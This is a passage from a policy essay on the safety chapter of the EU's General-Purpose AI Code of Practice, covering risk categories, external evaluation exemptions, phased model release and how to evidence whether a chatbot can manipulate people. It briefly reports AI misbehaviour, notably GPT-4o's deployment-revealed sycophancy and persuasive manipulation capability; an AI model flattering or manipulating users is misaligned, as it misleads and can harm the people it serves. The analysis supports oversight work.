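The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for companies with the most advanced models. Following it is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The Act itself is binding, and the Commission's powers to enforce it were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

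ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies following the code must pay particular attention to four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, a company has to describe how the harm could come about, evaluate its model, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. Monitoring therefore does not replace model evaluation.

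The code also requires evaluations by independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. According to an encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid this requirement if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark results, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This exception needs care when the risk is manipulation, because general benchmarks might not reveal a difference in persuasiveness like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o.

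Field evidence more directly affects how widely a company releases a model. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists phased access among the code's examples of safety measures. A company first offers the model to registered users, then opens it to others if monitoring goes well. This is much better than opening it to everyone at once, but each new phase brings in people whom the earlier record didn't cover. If registered business customers had no trouble with a chatbot, that is little evidence that it will be safe with lonely teenagers or professional scammers, so the company has to keep monitoring and can't assume the old rate of harm still holds.

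### When the proper tests are unethical

A company might object that nobody could meet the standard for an inability argument. To find out whether a chatbot can talk people out of their savings or into harming themselves, researchers would have to let it try. No ethics committee should allow that, let alone 4,600 attempts per task. Deployment is the only setting where people make real decisions with a chatbot's help, over months and with their own money. If we reject deployment records too, the company might say, it has no evidence left to offer.

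Finding out which harms happen, and to whom, requires looking at real use. Laboratory results may not carry over there, as King cautions, and deployment has revealed problems that tests missed, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The deployment record doesn't measure a model's ability to manipulate, even when that ability is hard to test. If a doctor can't safely give a patient a certain drug, she has to assume he might not tolerate it. Researchers can also test some steps of a serious manipulation without causing the harm, as Gressel and colleagues did when they asked people to install a harmless app. Such tests can't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but they can disprove a claim of inability before anyone is harmed.

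If the company still can't tell whether its model is able to manipulate people, it should say so in the safety case. Google DeepMind already puts a model in a separate category when it cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold, and applies safeguards in case it has. A chatbot company could do the same, and use its deployment record to help show that the safeguards are working.
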